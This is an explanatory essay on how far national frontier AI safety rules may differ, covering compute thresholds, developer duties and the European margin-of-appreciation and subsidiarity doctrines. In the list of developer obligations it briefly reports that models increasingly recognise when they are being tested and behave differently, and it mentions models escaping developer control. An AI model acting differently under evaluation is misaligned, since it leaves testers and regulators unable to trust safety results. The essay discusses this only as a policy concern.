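# How much national variation frontier AI safety rules can tolerate before risks cross borders

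## What frontier AI safety rules are, and how one country's choice affects another

Frontier AI safety rules are legal duties on the companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models. They mostly concern rare and very large harms, such as a model helping someone make a biological weapon, breaking into computer systems, or escaping its developer's control. Governments have begun writing these rules separately and in different ways. The European Union has a comprehensive AI law, the United States has no national equivalent, and China uses several narrower regulations, as Chee explains in *What are the emerging regulations to rein in AI harms?* (2026).

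Frontier models can be used outside the country where they were developed. A hospital in Nairobi may run on a model from California, and if the developer's tests missed a fault, it can affect patients in Nairobi, who had no vote on how much testing Californian law requires. This is a spillover, meaning a risk or harm that one jurisdiction's rule, or lack of one, imposes on people elsewhere. Without spillovers, countries could differ on AI safety as freely as they differ on shop opening hours. Because spillovers exist, someone has to work out which rules countries need to share.

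### Which models the rules cover

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. The term has no agreed definition beyond that, as *A Frugal AI Framework for India* (2026) points out, and nearly all proposed definitions are relative. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) defines frontier models by capability and sets no fixed threshold. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) includes any model no more than a year behind the state of the art on a broad set of standard tests.

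Relative definitions describe the frontier well but work poorly in law, because a developer cannot know before training where its model will rank, and the rank can change whenever a rival releases a model. Legislators wanted something they could count, so they settled on training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. For scale, one Nvidia A100, a chip common in AI data centres a few years ago, performs about 1.9 × 10^20 operations in a week at its rated speed (Heim and Koessler, *Training Compute Thresholds*, 2024).

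A compute threshold is a legal line on that scale, above which extra duties begin. The EU's line is 10^25 operations, or ten trillion trillion, which is roughly a thousand of those chips running at full capacity for a year. Under the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 51*, the law presumes that a model above the line has "high impact capabilities" and treats it as a systemic risk. The European Commission can also designate a model below the line if its capabilities or impact are equivalent. California's SB 53, a 2025 statute, sets its line ten times higher, at 10^26. The full text is in *California SB 53* (2025) on AGORA, a public archive of AI laws. A federal executive order used the same figure, according to *Beyond Training* (2026), but it is no longer in force.

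So jurisdictions already differ on which models their rules cover, before any difference in what they require of developers. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI models, estimates that Meta's Llama 3.1 405B was trained with 3.8 × 10^25 operations, which is above the European threshold and below the Californian one. Heim and Koessler report that training compute at the frontier grows about fourfold a year. At that rate, it takes about twenty months to grow tenfold, the gap between the two thresholds.

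Why count operations at all? Heim and Koessler argue that training compute tracks capability, at least roughly, because models trained with more of it tend to perform better. A developer can estimate it before training starts, which is more than anyone can say for a capability test. Outsiders such as cloud providers can check it without seeing the developer's secrets. It also tracks cost, so a threshold spares small firms. (The outside check is still mostly a possibility. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) finds that existing rules rely on figures that developers report about themselves.)

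Training compute is becoming a less reliable measure of capability, though. Better algorithms reach the same capability with less compute. Heim and Koessler cite estimates that refining a model after its main training run can improve it as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in training compute would. In 2024, this refinement usually took about 1% of the compute used in the original run, and Heim and Koessler advised regulators not to count it. The EU and California both count it, and later evidence favors their choice, because *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) finds that improvements come increasingly from techniques applied after initial training. Neither method counts inference compute, the computing power a model uses when it answers. In an example from *Beyond Training*, a capability takes 10^26 training operations in a model that answers in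 one pass, but perhaps only 10^24 in a model that reasons at length or tries many times. The second model would fall below both the EU and California thresholds.

A fixed threshold also covers more models every year. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) forecasts about 30 models above 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2027, with a plausible range of 10 to 80, and over 200 by 2030. The first in its data was xAI's Grok-3, in February 2025. Thresholds are still useful for what Heim and Koessler proposed, which was only a first filter to identify models that deserve a closer look. The safeguards each model needs would then depend on tests of the model itself.

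### What the rules ask of developers

Six kinds of obligation recur, in law or in companies' voluntary commitments.

- Capability testing checks whether a model can do dangerous things, such as finding and exploiting software flaws. Testers use standard question sets, or red teams, who attack the model the way an adversary would. Models increasingly recognise when they are in a test and behave differently, Bengio and colleagues warn, so a clean result proves less than it used to.
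- Security of model weights is protection against theft. The weights are the numbers that a model learns in training, and anyone who copies them has the model.
- A risk-management framework is a document in which the developer commits in advance to respond to danger in set ways. The usual form is "if-then": if tests show that a model could help a novice build a biological weapon, then the developer tightens security and access. Twelve companies published or updated such frameworks in 2025, mostly by choice; California has made them compulsory for the largest developers.
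- Incident reporting means telling an authority when something has gone wrong. SB 53 allows 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger.
- Release conditions are what a developer must do before anyone else gets the model. It might have to publish a summary of the risks, or start with a small group of vetted users. They matter most for an open-weight model, one whose weights the developer publishes so that anyone can run and modify it, because nobody can recall the copies.
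- Deployment rules apply to the model in use: who may have access, which uses are off limits, how providers label what the model produces. China, for instance, requires providers to register certain services before launch if regulators think they could shape public opinion, as Chee notes.

Many of these duties start when a model is released. But a developer can use a powerful model inside the company for months without offering it to the public, which is called internal deployment. Rules that apply only to products on sale don't cover this use. California's law covers it by requiring large developers to send the state regular summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use.

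### Four ways to divide the decision

Two invented countries, Alder and Birch, both want developers to test whether a new model could help someone build a biological weapon. Alder requires thirty days of testing before release, and Birch requires ten.

Under national discretion, each country sets its own rules. Alder can keep its thirty days, while Birch can keep its ten or drop the test altogether. A developer that sells in both countries has to satisfy both sets of rules.

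A uniform floor is a minimum obligation that every jurisdiction must impose and any may exceed. If the two governments agree on a floor of twenty days, Birch has to double its testing period and Alder doesn't have to change anything. EU lawyers call this minimum harmonisation. According to EUR-Lex, the EU's official law website, lawmakers often use it in recognition that some member states already have higher standards.

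Full harmonisation is a common rule that states may neither weaken nor exceed. If the rule is set at exactly twenty days, Birch's requirement rises from ten days and Alder's falls from thirty. Alder's parliament could not restore the lost days on its own, even after a near miss.

Mutual recognition keeps both national rules, but each country must admit products that are lawfully on sale in the other. A developer in Birch can test for ten days and then sell in Alder. Alder's thirty-day rule then binds only Alder's own developers, who will soon ask their government to justify it. According to EUR-Lex, EU law on goods lets a state refuse a product on legitimate public-interest grounds if the refusal is justified and proportionate. The European Commission lists public safety among those grounds. Public safety is the whole reason for a biological-weapons test, so countries could use this exception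 often enough to defeat mutual recognition. Adding a shared minimum testing period would help more. If it were twenty days, Alder would at least know that any model from Birch had been tested for that long.

### How risk crosses the border

In the example, Alder's officials can stop the model from Birch because it enters Alder as a product for sale. Risk can also cross the border in ways that give officials no chance to stop it.

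A developer that dislikes Alder's thirty-day requirement may move its training, staff or legal seat to Birch. Alder then loses control over how the company builds the model, but its people remain exposed to the model's risks.

The model can spread. People in Alder may download open weights from a server in Birch, or a developer elsewhere may reproduce the same capability. Rules about products sold in Alder don't apply in either case.

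An AI incident in one country can affect computers in another. A model running in Birch may break into computers in Alder because someone misuses it or because it malfunctions. Alder's authorities had no part in testing the model and may not learn for weeks where the attack came from.

### The arguments for variation and for uniformity

The plainest reason to let countries set different rules is that they want different things. Bengio and colleagues expect institutions, culture and the level of risk that people accept to vary between regions. *Aiming for AI Interoperability* (2026) predicts that governments will fit AI rules to their own security, economic and ethical priorities, as they do with financial regulation and health care. National officials also know things that an international body does not, such as which public services depend on which model and whether the local regulator has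 staff who can interpret a test report.

Limited knowledge is also a strong reason, for now, to let national rules vary. Bengio and colleagues find that evidence on whether current risk-management practices work in the real world is limited, and acting too early can entrench measures that do not work. Countries that try different rules can compare results. If a single worldwide rule turns out to be wrong, the mistake applies everywhere, and correcting it means reopening a negotiation among governments with divergent priorities. National rules also have a stronger claim to consent, because voters can remove a government whose rule they dislike but have no such power over a treaty body.

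The case for uniform rules starts from the fact that governments judge a safety rule by its effects on their own people. Part of the harm from a weak rule falls on foreigners, so even a conscientious government will tend to settle for too little safety. Most countries are exposed to the effects of weak rules made elsewhere. According to Bengio and colleagues, a small number of models, mostly from the United States and China, underlie applications that affect billions of people.

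Competition makes the problem worse because a country that believes its rivals are not taking precautions has a reason to skip its own. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) argues that talk of an AI arms race has led states to defer or dilute concrete constraints, both at home and in international agreements. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025) describes the dilemma facing Britain as a middle-sized country. Strict rules might deny its people the benefits of AI without much reducing the global risk, while doing nothing would leave them exposed with few tools to defend themselves.

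Differences between national rules also raise developers' costs. *Position* (2026), a paper in favour of common technical standards, observes that the same system may count as low-risk in one country and high-risk in another, in which case the developer pays for duplicate assessments and is unsure what the law requires.

The arguments for experiment and for uniformity both have weaknesses. The argument for experiment works well when a failure hurts only the people who chose to take the risk. But if Birch's ten-day test misses something, Alder is exposed too, without having agreed to the experiment. The argument for uniformity assumes that governments would agree on a good rule, but the agreements that *Mutually Assured Deregulation* describes are weak. The G7's reports on advanced models, for example, are voluntary. Even *Position*, which favours common standards, concedes that they can entrench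 large firms and shut out small ones and firms from poorer countries.

Limited government capacity is a problem both for leaving rules to national discretion and for setting a shared minimum standard. The World Internet Conference assessed 24 countries and found that fewer than 30% had relatively stable arrangements for reporting risk incidents and sharing near misses. In countries without such arrangements, national discretion may mean that there is no rule, and many governments could not yet enforce a minimum standard.

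Bengio and colleagues treat whether and where countries need to coordinate as an open question. The question is easier to answer for one obligation at a time. Local choice could well be justified for labelling chatbot output but not for securing model weights, and a single verdict on "AI regulation" would hide that difference.

### Why borrow from European courts

European judges have spent decades on a similar problem, deciding how much states may differ in applying a shared standard. Two doctrines address it. The margin of appreciation, which judges developed, is the room that the European Court of Human Rights leaves a state in deciding how to meet its duties under the European Convention on Human Rights. Subsidiarity, which governments wrote into the EU treaties, allows a higher level of government to act only where lower levels cannot achieve the aim well enough themselves. These doctrines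 are useful here because they break a large political dispute into smaller questions that one can ask about each safety obligation, such as how far states already agree and whether one country could achieve the aim alone.

The doctrines have legal force only where their treaties apply. The Convention binds only the states that are party to it, and the EU's version of subsidiarity applies only within the EU. The United States and China, which together produced almost nine in ten of the notable AI models of 2024 by the count that Bengio and colleagues cite, belong to neither system. No court can use either doctrine to strike down an American or Chinese AI rule, so for those countries the doctrines are only a way of thinking about the problem.

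The analogy is imperfect because the Strasbourg court mostly judges how a state treats people within its own jurisdiction, while spillovers affect people outside it. Subsidiarity fits better, because its test is whether a problem is too large, or its effects too widespread, for one state to deal with.

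## Margin of appreciation: how the European Court of Human Rights decides how much discretion a state has

The European Court of Human Rights in Strasbourg is part of the Council of Europe, an organisation of 46 states that is separate from the EU. People and companies can apply to it once they have run out of options in their national courts. The judges decide whether something a state has done, or failed to do, is allowed under the European Convention on Human Rights, but they do not write rules for states. The margin of appreciation is how far they defer to the state's own judgment. The Convention's text did not mention it until 2021.

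### A schoolbook and a newspaper

*Handyside v. The United Kingdom* (1976) sets out the order of questions that the European Court of Human Rights still follows when deciding how much discretion a state has. In 1971 Richard Handyside, a London publisher, was about to bring out *The Little Red Schoolbook*, a Danish reference book for schoolchildren with 26 of its 208 pages on sex. Police seized about 1,200 copies, magistrates fined him £50 under the obscenity laws, and the authorities destroyed the seized copies after he lost his appeal. He complained to Strasbourg that Britain had violated his freedom of expression, which Article 10 of the European Convention on Human Rights protects.

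The judges first found that the state had interfered with a right, and the government did not deny it. But Article 10 permits an interference that has a basis in law, pursues one of a list of legitimate aims and is "necessary in a democratic society". The obscenity statutes supplied the legal basis. The judges accepted that the state's real aim was to protect morals, which is on the list, although Handyside argued that the authorities wanted to silence a publisher whose politics they disliked.

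The remaining question was whether the restriction was necessary. The judges interpreted "necessary" as stricter than "useful" but less strict than "indispensable". A restriction must meet a pressing social need and be proportionate to its aim, and the state's reasons for it must be "relevant and sufficient".

National authorities first assess whether a need is pressing, because European states have no uniform conception of morals and each state's officials know better what their own society requires. The court then reviews that assessment against the whole case and makes the final decision. This approach was a middle course between two proposals. The British government wanted the court to check only that the English judges had acted reasonably and in good faith. Some members of the European Commission of Human Rights, a body that then screened cases, wanted the Strasbourg judges to examine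 the book and decide for themselves.

The court ruled for Britain by thirteen votes to one. In Handyside's favour, the book circulated freely in most member states, and a Scottish magistrate had acquitted a Glasgow bookseller prosecuted over it. The court answered that Article 10 allows states to restrict speech but never requires them to, so leniency elsewhere did not prove that the restrictions in London were unnecessary. Judge Mosler, the only dissenter, argued that the measures could not have protected the young people they were meant for, because the police had missed more than 90% of the print run.

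The European Court of Human Rights applied the same test in *The Sunday Times v. The United Kingdom* (1979) and reached the opposite result. Between 1958 and 1961, Distillers sold sedatives containing thalidomide in Britain, including to pregnant women, and some 450 babies were born with severe deformities. A decade later, hundreds of claims were still open. In September 1972, the *Sunday Times* criticized the proposed settlement and promised a further article on how the disaster had happened. The Attorney General obtained an injunction against that article on the ground that it would prejudge the litigation, and the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, backed him.

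The aim this time was to maintain the authority of the judiciary, another aim listed in Article 10. Britain again relied on its margin. The Court replied that the authority of the courts is a "far more objective notion" than morals and that member states' laws had a good deal in common on it, so it examined the facts much more closely. The draft article was moderate and summarised the arguments on both sides. Parliament and the press had already debated the affair at length. The English courts had lifted the injunction in 1976 with some of the claims still open, which led the Court to question whether it had ever been necessary. The Court found a violation and added that a state can act carefully and in good faith and still break the Convention.

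But the vote was eleven to nine. The nine dissenters also applied the *Handyside* test, and thought the House of Lords was better placed to judge the danger to English justice. Judges who agree on every step can still disagree about how much to trust a state, because no formula sets the margin.

### What makes the margin wider or narrower

In *S. and Marper v. The United Kingdom* (2008), a case about police DNA records, the European Court of Human Rights was more explicit than before about what it weighs. It named the nature of the right, its importance to the individual, and the nature and purpose of the interference, and said that the margin widens where member states have no consensus. Five main factors emerge from this judgment, the earlier cases and a later case on advertising.

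| Factor | Wider margin | Narrower margin |
|---|---|---|
| Importance of the right | The measure leaves a person's key interests alone | The measure affects intimate life or identity, or the threat to the right is serious |
| European consensus | National laws differ | Most national laws agree |
| Objectivity of the aim | The aim depends on local values, like morals | The aim means much the same everywhere, like the authority of the courts |
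| Local knowledge | Officials on the spot know things that foreign judges do not | The relevant facts are the same from anywhere |
| Domestic process | Parliament and the courts examined the measure closely | Nobody weighed the alternatives |

The last row draws most on *Animal Defenders International v. the United Kingdom* (2013). An animal-rights group wanted to broadcast an advertisement in which a girl played a caged primate. The body that clears television advertisements refused it because British law bans political advertising on television and radio. According to a summary of the case, the ban applies to any organisation that is mainly political, whatever its advertisement contains. It is meant to stop powerful groups from buying influence through airtime.

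The court upheld the ban by nine votes to eight. O Fathaigh's *Animal Defenders v UK* (2013) says the decision "departed substantially" from the court's earlier case law on political advertising. The court had ruled against a similar Swiss ban in 2001. Sussex Media Law's *ECtHR Dismisses Animal Defenders "Political Advertising" Art.10 application* (2013) reports that the majority gave considerable weight to Parliament and the British courts having both examined the ban and thought it necessary. The majority reasoned that the stronger the general case for such a rule, the less its effect on one applicant matters. Five of the dissenters answered that the court must still apply its own standards, even when a parliament has done careful work.

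A compute threshold is a blunt rule of the same kind, since some models above it are harmless. If the developer of a harmless model challenged the threshold, a government could defend it under the majority's approach by showing that legislators had taken evidence on where to set it and considered alternatives. A threshold that a minister picked without consulting anyone would be harder to defend.

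### How the judges count consensus

The court has no set number of states needed for a consensus. It looks at Council of Europe treaties and recommendations, then at national laws. *S. and Marper* illustrates this method. British police had taken fingerprints and DNA from a boy accused of attempted robbery and from a man accused of harassing his partner. The boy was acquitted and the man's case ended without a conviction, but the police kept both sets of records indefinitely, as the law allowed.

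The judges found that the great majority of member states with working DNA databases required the police to destroy suspects' DNA samples after an acquittal, either immediately or within a limited time. Within the United Kingdom, Scotland kept them only for adults charged with violent or sexual offences, and normally for three years. England, Wales and Northern Ireland appeared to be alone in Europe in keeping the records indefinitely, for suspects of any age and almost any offence. The court held that the strong consensus among member states narrowed Britain's margin of appreciation, and it unanimously found a violation.

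Critics object that whether the court finds a consensus among states depends on what the judges choose to compare. Most states had let *The Little Red Schoolbook* circulate, which looks like a consensus against Britain, but in *Handyside* the court compared conceptions of morals and found no agreement. In the *Sunday Times* case, the dissenters pointed out that most member states had nothing like the English law of contempt. The majority asked a broader question, about the authority of courts in general, and found agreement. Both choices are defensible, but the court's method doesn't require either.

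Counting how many states agree would also be awkward for AI. Of the 46 member states, 27 belong to the EU and share a single AI Act. A judge could treat that as 27 states in agreement or as one legislative decision. The court would also be surveying European laws, although most frontier models come from the United States and China.

### The duty to protect people from companies

In all these cases, the applicant complained about something the state itself had done. With frontier AI, the likely source of harm is a private developer, and the Convention does not bind private companies directly. It does, however, require states to protect people from one another, under duties known as positive obligations. Someone harmed by a company can therefore bring a case against the state that failed to prevent the harm.

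The Council of Europe's *CDDH Handbook on Human Rights and Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a guide for government officials, collects the relevant case law, much of which comes from dangerous industries. In *Öneryıldız v. Turkey* (2004), methane exploded at a rubbish tip and killed people living nearby, and the court held that regulation of such sites must include procedures for finding faults and errors. In *Vilnes v. Norway* (2013), the court held that the state should have made sure that North Sea divers had essential information about the risks of decompression. The counterparts in AI safety are testing and publishing risk assessments.

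In these cases the judges have no interference to examine, so they ask whether the authorities knew or should have known of a real risk and whether they took reasonable steps against it. It is enough that a reasonably available measure had a real prospect of changing the outcome or reducing the damage; the applicant need not prove that it would have prevented the harm.

States normally have a wide margin in choosing those steps, because there are many ways to regulate an industry. The margin shrinks as the threat becomes more serious. If a few people bear a heavy burden for the benefit of everyone else, the state has to justify that with detailed and rigorous data. The Council of Europe concludes that states can expect some margin in regulating AI companies, but that this margin "could be significantly limited" where AI systems pose serious risks to human rights. That is a reasonable reading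 of the older cases, but it is still a prediction, because the court has not yet directly addressed AI, although it has ruled on facial recognition.

Companies also have Convention rights, including rights to property and free expression, so a state can breach the Convention by regulating too much or too little. Suppose Alder and Birch, the two invented countries with thirty-day and ten-day tests for biological-weapons risk, had both signed the Convention. A developer could challenge Alder's thirty days as a disproportionate interference with its business. Someone in Birch harmed by a badly tested model could argue that ten days was too little protection. The margin is the range of testing periods that would survive both challenges. The court would not choose a period within that range, and if both countries' periods fell inside it, both could keep their rules.

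### The pioneer's special responsibility

In *S. and Marper*, Britain argued that it was at the forefront of using DNA to detect crime, so comparisons with countries whose databases were smaller and less developed counted for little. AI companies and their governments would recognise this argument. But the court said in paragraph 112 that any state claiming a pioneer role in new technologies "bears special responsibility for striking the right balance".

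It makes sense not to give a country more deference for being the first to use a technology widely. It has no foreign experience to learn from, so it will be the first to make harmful mistakes. Giving it more deference would make supervision weakest when the least is known about the technology.

The Council of Europe repeats the sentence in its AI handbook's passage on the margin of appreciation and applies it to new technologies in general. The original case was narrower, because it concerned Britain's use of technology on its own suspects, not a private industry in Britain whose products other people would use. Britain had also departed from a strong consensus, so the judgment does not show whether pioneer status alone would have narrowed its margin. It seems natural to extend the principle to governments that promote their AI developers, since they seek the benefits of being first and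 have the best chance to see the dangers early. But the most likely pioneers in frontier AI, the United States and China, are not parties to the Convention.

### What happens when the doctrine meets AI safety

Some of the factors apply easily to AI rules. Whether a model gives a novice usable help with a pathogen is a question of fact with the same answer in every country, so it is closer to the authority of the courts than to morals. The question of what a chatbot may tell a twelve-year-old about sex is much like the one in *Handyside*, and countries could reasonably answer it differently. How much risk to accept in return for a model's benefits falls between the two. Better evidence would narrow the disagreement, but part of it is about values.

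Judge Mosler's dissent may also remain persuasive. A country that restricts an open-weight model while copies remain available on servers abroad is in the same position as the London police, who held 1,200 books while nearly 19,000 were in circulation.

The doctrine is much harder to apply to harm suffered by people outside the state. States owe Convention rights to people within their jurisdiction, which ordinarily means people on their territory. The exceptions mostly involve physical control, as when a state's soldiers occupy foreign land or its agents detain someone abroad. If a model that Birch failed to regulate damages a hospital in Alder, the patients are very unlikely to be within Birch's jurisdiction, so Birch would almost certainly owe them nothing under the Convention, even though it could have prevented the harm. The patients could bring a case against Alder for failing to protect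 them, but Alder may have had no access to the model and no reasonable means of stopping it.

Beyond the gap in the court's powers, harm abroad also undermines the usual reason for deference. In *Handyside* the judges trusted national authorities because of their close contact with their own society. Here that contact is a reason for caution, because Birch's ministers hear from Birch's developers, workers and voters and have no particular reason to hear from Alder's patients.

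### The critics and the defenders

Eyal Benvenisti, an international lawyer, had already criticized the doctrine along related lines in *Margin of Appreciation, Consensus, and Universal Standards* (1999). He argued that a court undermines the claim that human rights are universal when it lets their content vary between countries. Deference may be acceptable when a policy affects the whole population alike, because elections can then correct it. It is much harder to justify when a majority imposes a burden on a minority that keeps losing elections, because the court is sending those people back to a political process that has already failed them. Foster observes in *Fifty years after Handyside* that the prosecution revealed a good deal about the public morals of the British establishment, which raises the question of whose morals the court was deferring to in that case.

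Foreigners are an extreme case of Benvenisti's minority, because they have no vote at all. In *Sovereigns as Trustees of Humanity* (2013), he compares a state today to the owner of a small flat in a crowded block, whose actions affect the neighbours. An older comparison was to the owner of a detached mansion. He argues from this interdependence, and from the equal moral worth of people everywhere, that governments have some duty to account to the foreigners their decisions affect. They should hear those people and weigh their interests. They may still put their own citizens first, but they should avoid harming foreigners when they can do so without any loss to their own citizens.

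For Birch, this would mean inviting comments from Alder before settling on a ten-day test, and explaining in writing why ten days was enough. Because Birch could still choose ten days, the duty is easier to accept than a uniform floor, but also much weaker. Birch could hear Alder's objections and change nothing, and Alder would have no court in which to complain. Still, the written explanation would give Alder's officials something specific to dispute, and some weak rules stay in force mainly because nobody has had to defend them.

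In *Two Concepts of the Margin of Appreciation* (2006), the legal philosopher George Letsas argues that judges use the phrase for two separate ideas. Sometimes they mean that the state stayed within the limits of the right, but the ordinary proportionality test has already settled that, so mentioning a margin adds nothing. At other times they mean that an international court should defer to the state, whatever the right requires. The applicant may then lose without learning whether the state violated the right. Letsas also objects to the use of consensus, because it makes little sense to let a majority of states define a right if its purpose is to protect a person against majority preferences.

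The doctrine's defenders reply that the court still supervises states when it defers to them. Dean Spielmann, a Strasbourg judge who later became the court's president, argued in *Allowing the Right Margin* (2012) that the margin gives national judges an incentive to apply the Convention properly themselves. He evidently did not think this meant the state would always win, since a year later he dissented with Tulkens and Laffranque in *Animal Defenders*. They accepted that a state may adopt general rules that produce some hard cases, but would still have ruled for the animal-rights group.

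Andrew Legg answered Letsas more directly in *The Margin of Appreciation in International Human Rights Law* (2012). He argued that a judge who is unsure what a right requires has good reason to give weight to the views of people with more expertise or a democratic mandate, and to what other states do, without letting them define the right. Kanstantsin Dzehtsiarou argued in *European Consensus and the Legitimacy of the European Court of Human Rights* (2015) that consensus works as a presumption, which judges can set aside for good reasons. The court depends on states to carry out its judgments, and they are more likely to do so when a ruling builds on standards that most of them already accept.

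Legg seems to have the stronger argument about safety rules. Judges cannot derive a required number of days of testing from the right to life, however they interpret it, and they would be unwise to ignore a regulator that had run the tests. But his reasons for deference depend on who bears the risk. Birch's parliament has a mandate only from the people of Birch, and its officials may well understand Birch's hospitals but know less about Alder's than Alder's own officials do. Legg's reasons therefore give Birch much less claim to deference on harm that crosses the border.

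## Subsidiarity: the EU test for moving a rule to a higher level

Strasbourg judges decide how far to defer to a choice that a state has already made. At an earlier stage, EU lawmakers must apply the subsidiarity test to decide whether to leave the choice to the states at all. If they misapply the test, a different court, the Court of Justice of the European Union in Luxembourg, can annul their law.

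### The two conditions

Where the Union and its member states share power, Article 5(3) of the Treaty on European Union allows the Union to act only if member states cannot sufficiently achieve the aim themselves and the Union can achieve it better "by reason of the scale or effects of the proposed action". The Court of Justice of the European Union restated this test in *Philip Morris* (2016), a case about menthol cigarettes. The European Parliament's *The principle of subsidiarity* lists the internal market, the main legal basis of the AI Act, among the areas of shared power.

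Suppose Alder and Birch, with their different weapons tests, are both EU members. Alder wants to protect its hospitals from models built in Birch but has no say over how Birch's developers train or test them, so the first condition is met. The second condition is not met if nobody in Brussels can evaluate a model either, because a common rule would then only move the failure to the EU level.

Lawyers distinguish subsidiarity from conferral and proportionality. If the EU proposed a common thirty-day test, they would first ask whether the treaties give it any power over model testing (conferral), then whether Alder and Birch could do the job well enough themselves (subsidiarity). They would also ask whether twenty days would work as well as thirty (proportionality).

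### Ashtrays, phone bills and menthol

In 1998 the EU banned almost all tobacco advertising and sponsorship. The treaty ruled out harmonising health laws as such, so lawmakers relied on their power to improve the internal market. Germany sued, and in *Tobacco Advertising* (2000) the Court of Justice of the European Union annulled the whole directive. The court accepted that differing national rules might obstruct trade in newspapers and magazines, but found that banning tobacco advertisements on café ashtrays and parasols did nothing to help trade in those products. The directive also let states set stricter rules and did not oblige them to admit products that met the common ones.

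The judges held that the treaty gave the EU no general power to regulate the market. Having decided the case on conferral, they did not examine Germany's other arguments. The case is still the best-known defeat for EU harmonisation. Germany also challenged the narrower directive that followed in 2003 and lost, according to vLex, a legal database.

The Court accepted that a common ban on certain kinds of sponsorship could be justified because some sports events had moved from countries that banned tobacco sponsorship to countries that allowed it. It did not accept the advantage that advertising agencies enjoyed in lenient countries as a justification, calling it "remote and indirect". It also held that lawmakers may act to prevent future obstacles to trade only if those obstacles are likely. By that standard, a lawmaker who wants a common AI rule because developers might relocate needs some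 evidence that they will.

The outcome of *Vodafone* (2010) did depend partly on subsidiarity. In 2007 the EU capped what mobile operators could charge customers for calls made abroad and what the foreign network could charge the customer's operator. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *The Roaming Regulation is valid* (2010), a roaming call then cost customers €1.15 a minute on average, more than five times the cost of the wholesale service. Four large operators challenged the retail cap.

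The judges treated the EU's power to act, proportionality and subsidiarity as separate questions. The EU had the power to act because national governments were under pressure to cap retail prices and would probably have done so in different ways. The retail cap was proportionate because lower wholesale rates would not necessarily have led to lower prices for customers, and because the measure was temporary and followed an exhaustive study of alternatives. On subsidiarity, the Court reasoned that retail and wholesale prices depended on each other, so lawmakers could reasonably want one framework for both.

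Roaming resembles the AI problem quite closely. A German regulator could cap what German customers paid, but not what a Spanish network charged the German operator for carrying the call. Similarly, Alder can set rules for a hospital that uses a model, but it can't control the decisions in Birch that made the model safe or unsafe. The first condition is easy to meet when a regulator can regulate only one side of a transaction.

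*Philip Morris* is less convincing. A 2014 directive banned cigarettes with characterising flavours, delaying the ban on menthol until May 2020. Lawmakers expected the flavour ban to reduce smoking by 0.5% to 0.8% over five years. The challengers argued that member states could protect health themselves, and that the EU had merely recited a standard formula to claim otherwise.

The Court answered that the directive had two aims, a smoothly working tobacco market and a high level of health protection. Even if states might do better on health, it said, leaving the matter to them would mean some allowed menthol while others banned it, which would defeat the market aim. Because the two aims depended on each other, the EU could pursue both. The judges quoted both halves of the treaty test but framed the question as whether the EU could achieve the objective *better*.

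This makes the test very easy to pass. States acting separately can never remove the differences between them, so any law that aims partly at harmonisation meets the first condition. Anyone who borrows the test for AI should therefore define the aim as protection from a particular harm, without mentioning uniformity. If the aim is to stop models from helping novices to make pathogens, Alder might be able to achieve it alone, and one can check whether it can. Checking is pointless if the aim is to have one testing rule for the whole market, because no state can achieve that alone.

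### Whether the Court has ever annulled a law for breaching subsidiarity

Miettinen and Tervo note that the Court has never annulled an EU measure for breaching subsidiarity. Moens and Trone's *Subsidiarity as Judicial and Legislative Review Principles in the European Union* (2014) calls the Court's standard of review "very weak" and its enforcement of the principle ineffective. A Solicitors Journal commentary on *Vodafone* found the judges deferential on proportionality and, if anything, more so on subsidiarity, since they asked only whether lawmakers could legitimately take the view they took.

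A clean record might mean that lawmakers obey the rule, but it might also mean that they have learned which justifications the judges will accept. Weatherill's *The Limits of Legislative Harmonization Ten Years after Tobacco Advertising* (2011) describes the Court's case law on harmonisation as a drafting guide, which lawmakers used to write accepted justifications into the next law.

Davies (2006), in *Subsidiarity*, raises a deeper objection, that the principle is the wrong tool for protecting states. Subsidiarity takes the EU's aim as given and tests only who should carry it out. States usually complain that the aim matters less than the national policy it displaces, but the principle gives judges no way to weigh the two. Davies would rather have judges ask, as part of proportionality, whether the gain from a common rule is worth the loss of national autonomy. This objection has some force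 for AI. Most governments want to keep models from spreading weapons knowledge, but they have no common aim for what chatbots may say, so a test that presumes a shared aim is little help there.

Light review has a decent defence, since judges have no special skill at the political and economic predictions needed to decide whether 27 governments could have solved a problem separately. Strasbourg judges often defer for similar reasons, and Gerards (2011), in *Pluralism, Deference and the Margin of Appreciation Doctrine*, recommends that the EU courts learn from the clearer structure of the margin of appreciation. But Strasbourg's deference to a state preserves that state's freedom, while a Luxembourg court that defers to the EU's lawmakers on subsidiarity lets them take some of it away.

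The Court now has an opportunity to be stricter. France's National Assembly, at the request of a minority of its members, has challenged an EU regulation that requires states to help others facing heavy migration, including by taking in asylum seekers. It is the first national parliament to use a procedure the Lisbon Treaty created for such cases, according to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Advocate General's Opinion in Case C-553/24* (2026). Advocate General Tamara Ćapeta advised the judges in June 2026 that the challenge should fail. In her view, only one of the Assembly's five claims was really about subsidiarity, and the EU's reasons for acting seemed sound.

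But she also urged the Court to demand more from lawmakers. She argued that harmonisation should serve some other goal and never be the goal itself, and that lawmakers should explain, without stock phrases, why EU action is needed in the particular case. That would close the loophole in *Philip Morris*. Her opinion does not bind the judges. The AI Act's recital on subsidiarity would look weak by her standard, because it mostly repeats the treaty's wording. But a court would also read the Commission's original proposal, which gave fuller reasons: AI can be part of any product that circulates in the market, and diverging national laws would obstruct that trade.

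### The warning procedure for national parliaments

National parliaments check subsidiarity before any judge does. A protocol to the treaties gives them eight weeks from receiving a draft law to object that it breaches the principle. Each country has two votes, one for each chamber if its parliament has two. If objections reach a third of the votes, or a quarter for proposals on police and criminal justice, the Commission must review its draft, a procedure known as the "yellow card". It may still keep the draft unchanged if it gives reasons. If objections reach a majority and the Commission keeps the draft, the EU's lawmakers must consider the subsidiarity complaint before going further, and either the European Parliament or the Council can then stop the proposal.

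By the end of 2024, parliaments had issued three yellow cards and had never reached a majority. In 2012 they objected to a proposal on the right to strike, and the Commission withdrew it while denying any breach of subsidiarity. They objected in 2013 to a proposal for a European public prosecutor, and in 2016 to new rules on workers whom employers send temporarily to another member state. The Commission went ahead with both proposals. Ten of the eleven countries behind the 2016 objection were in central and eastern Europe, whose companies stood to lose business under the new rules, so they probably objected partly to protect that business and not only because of the level at which the decision was made.

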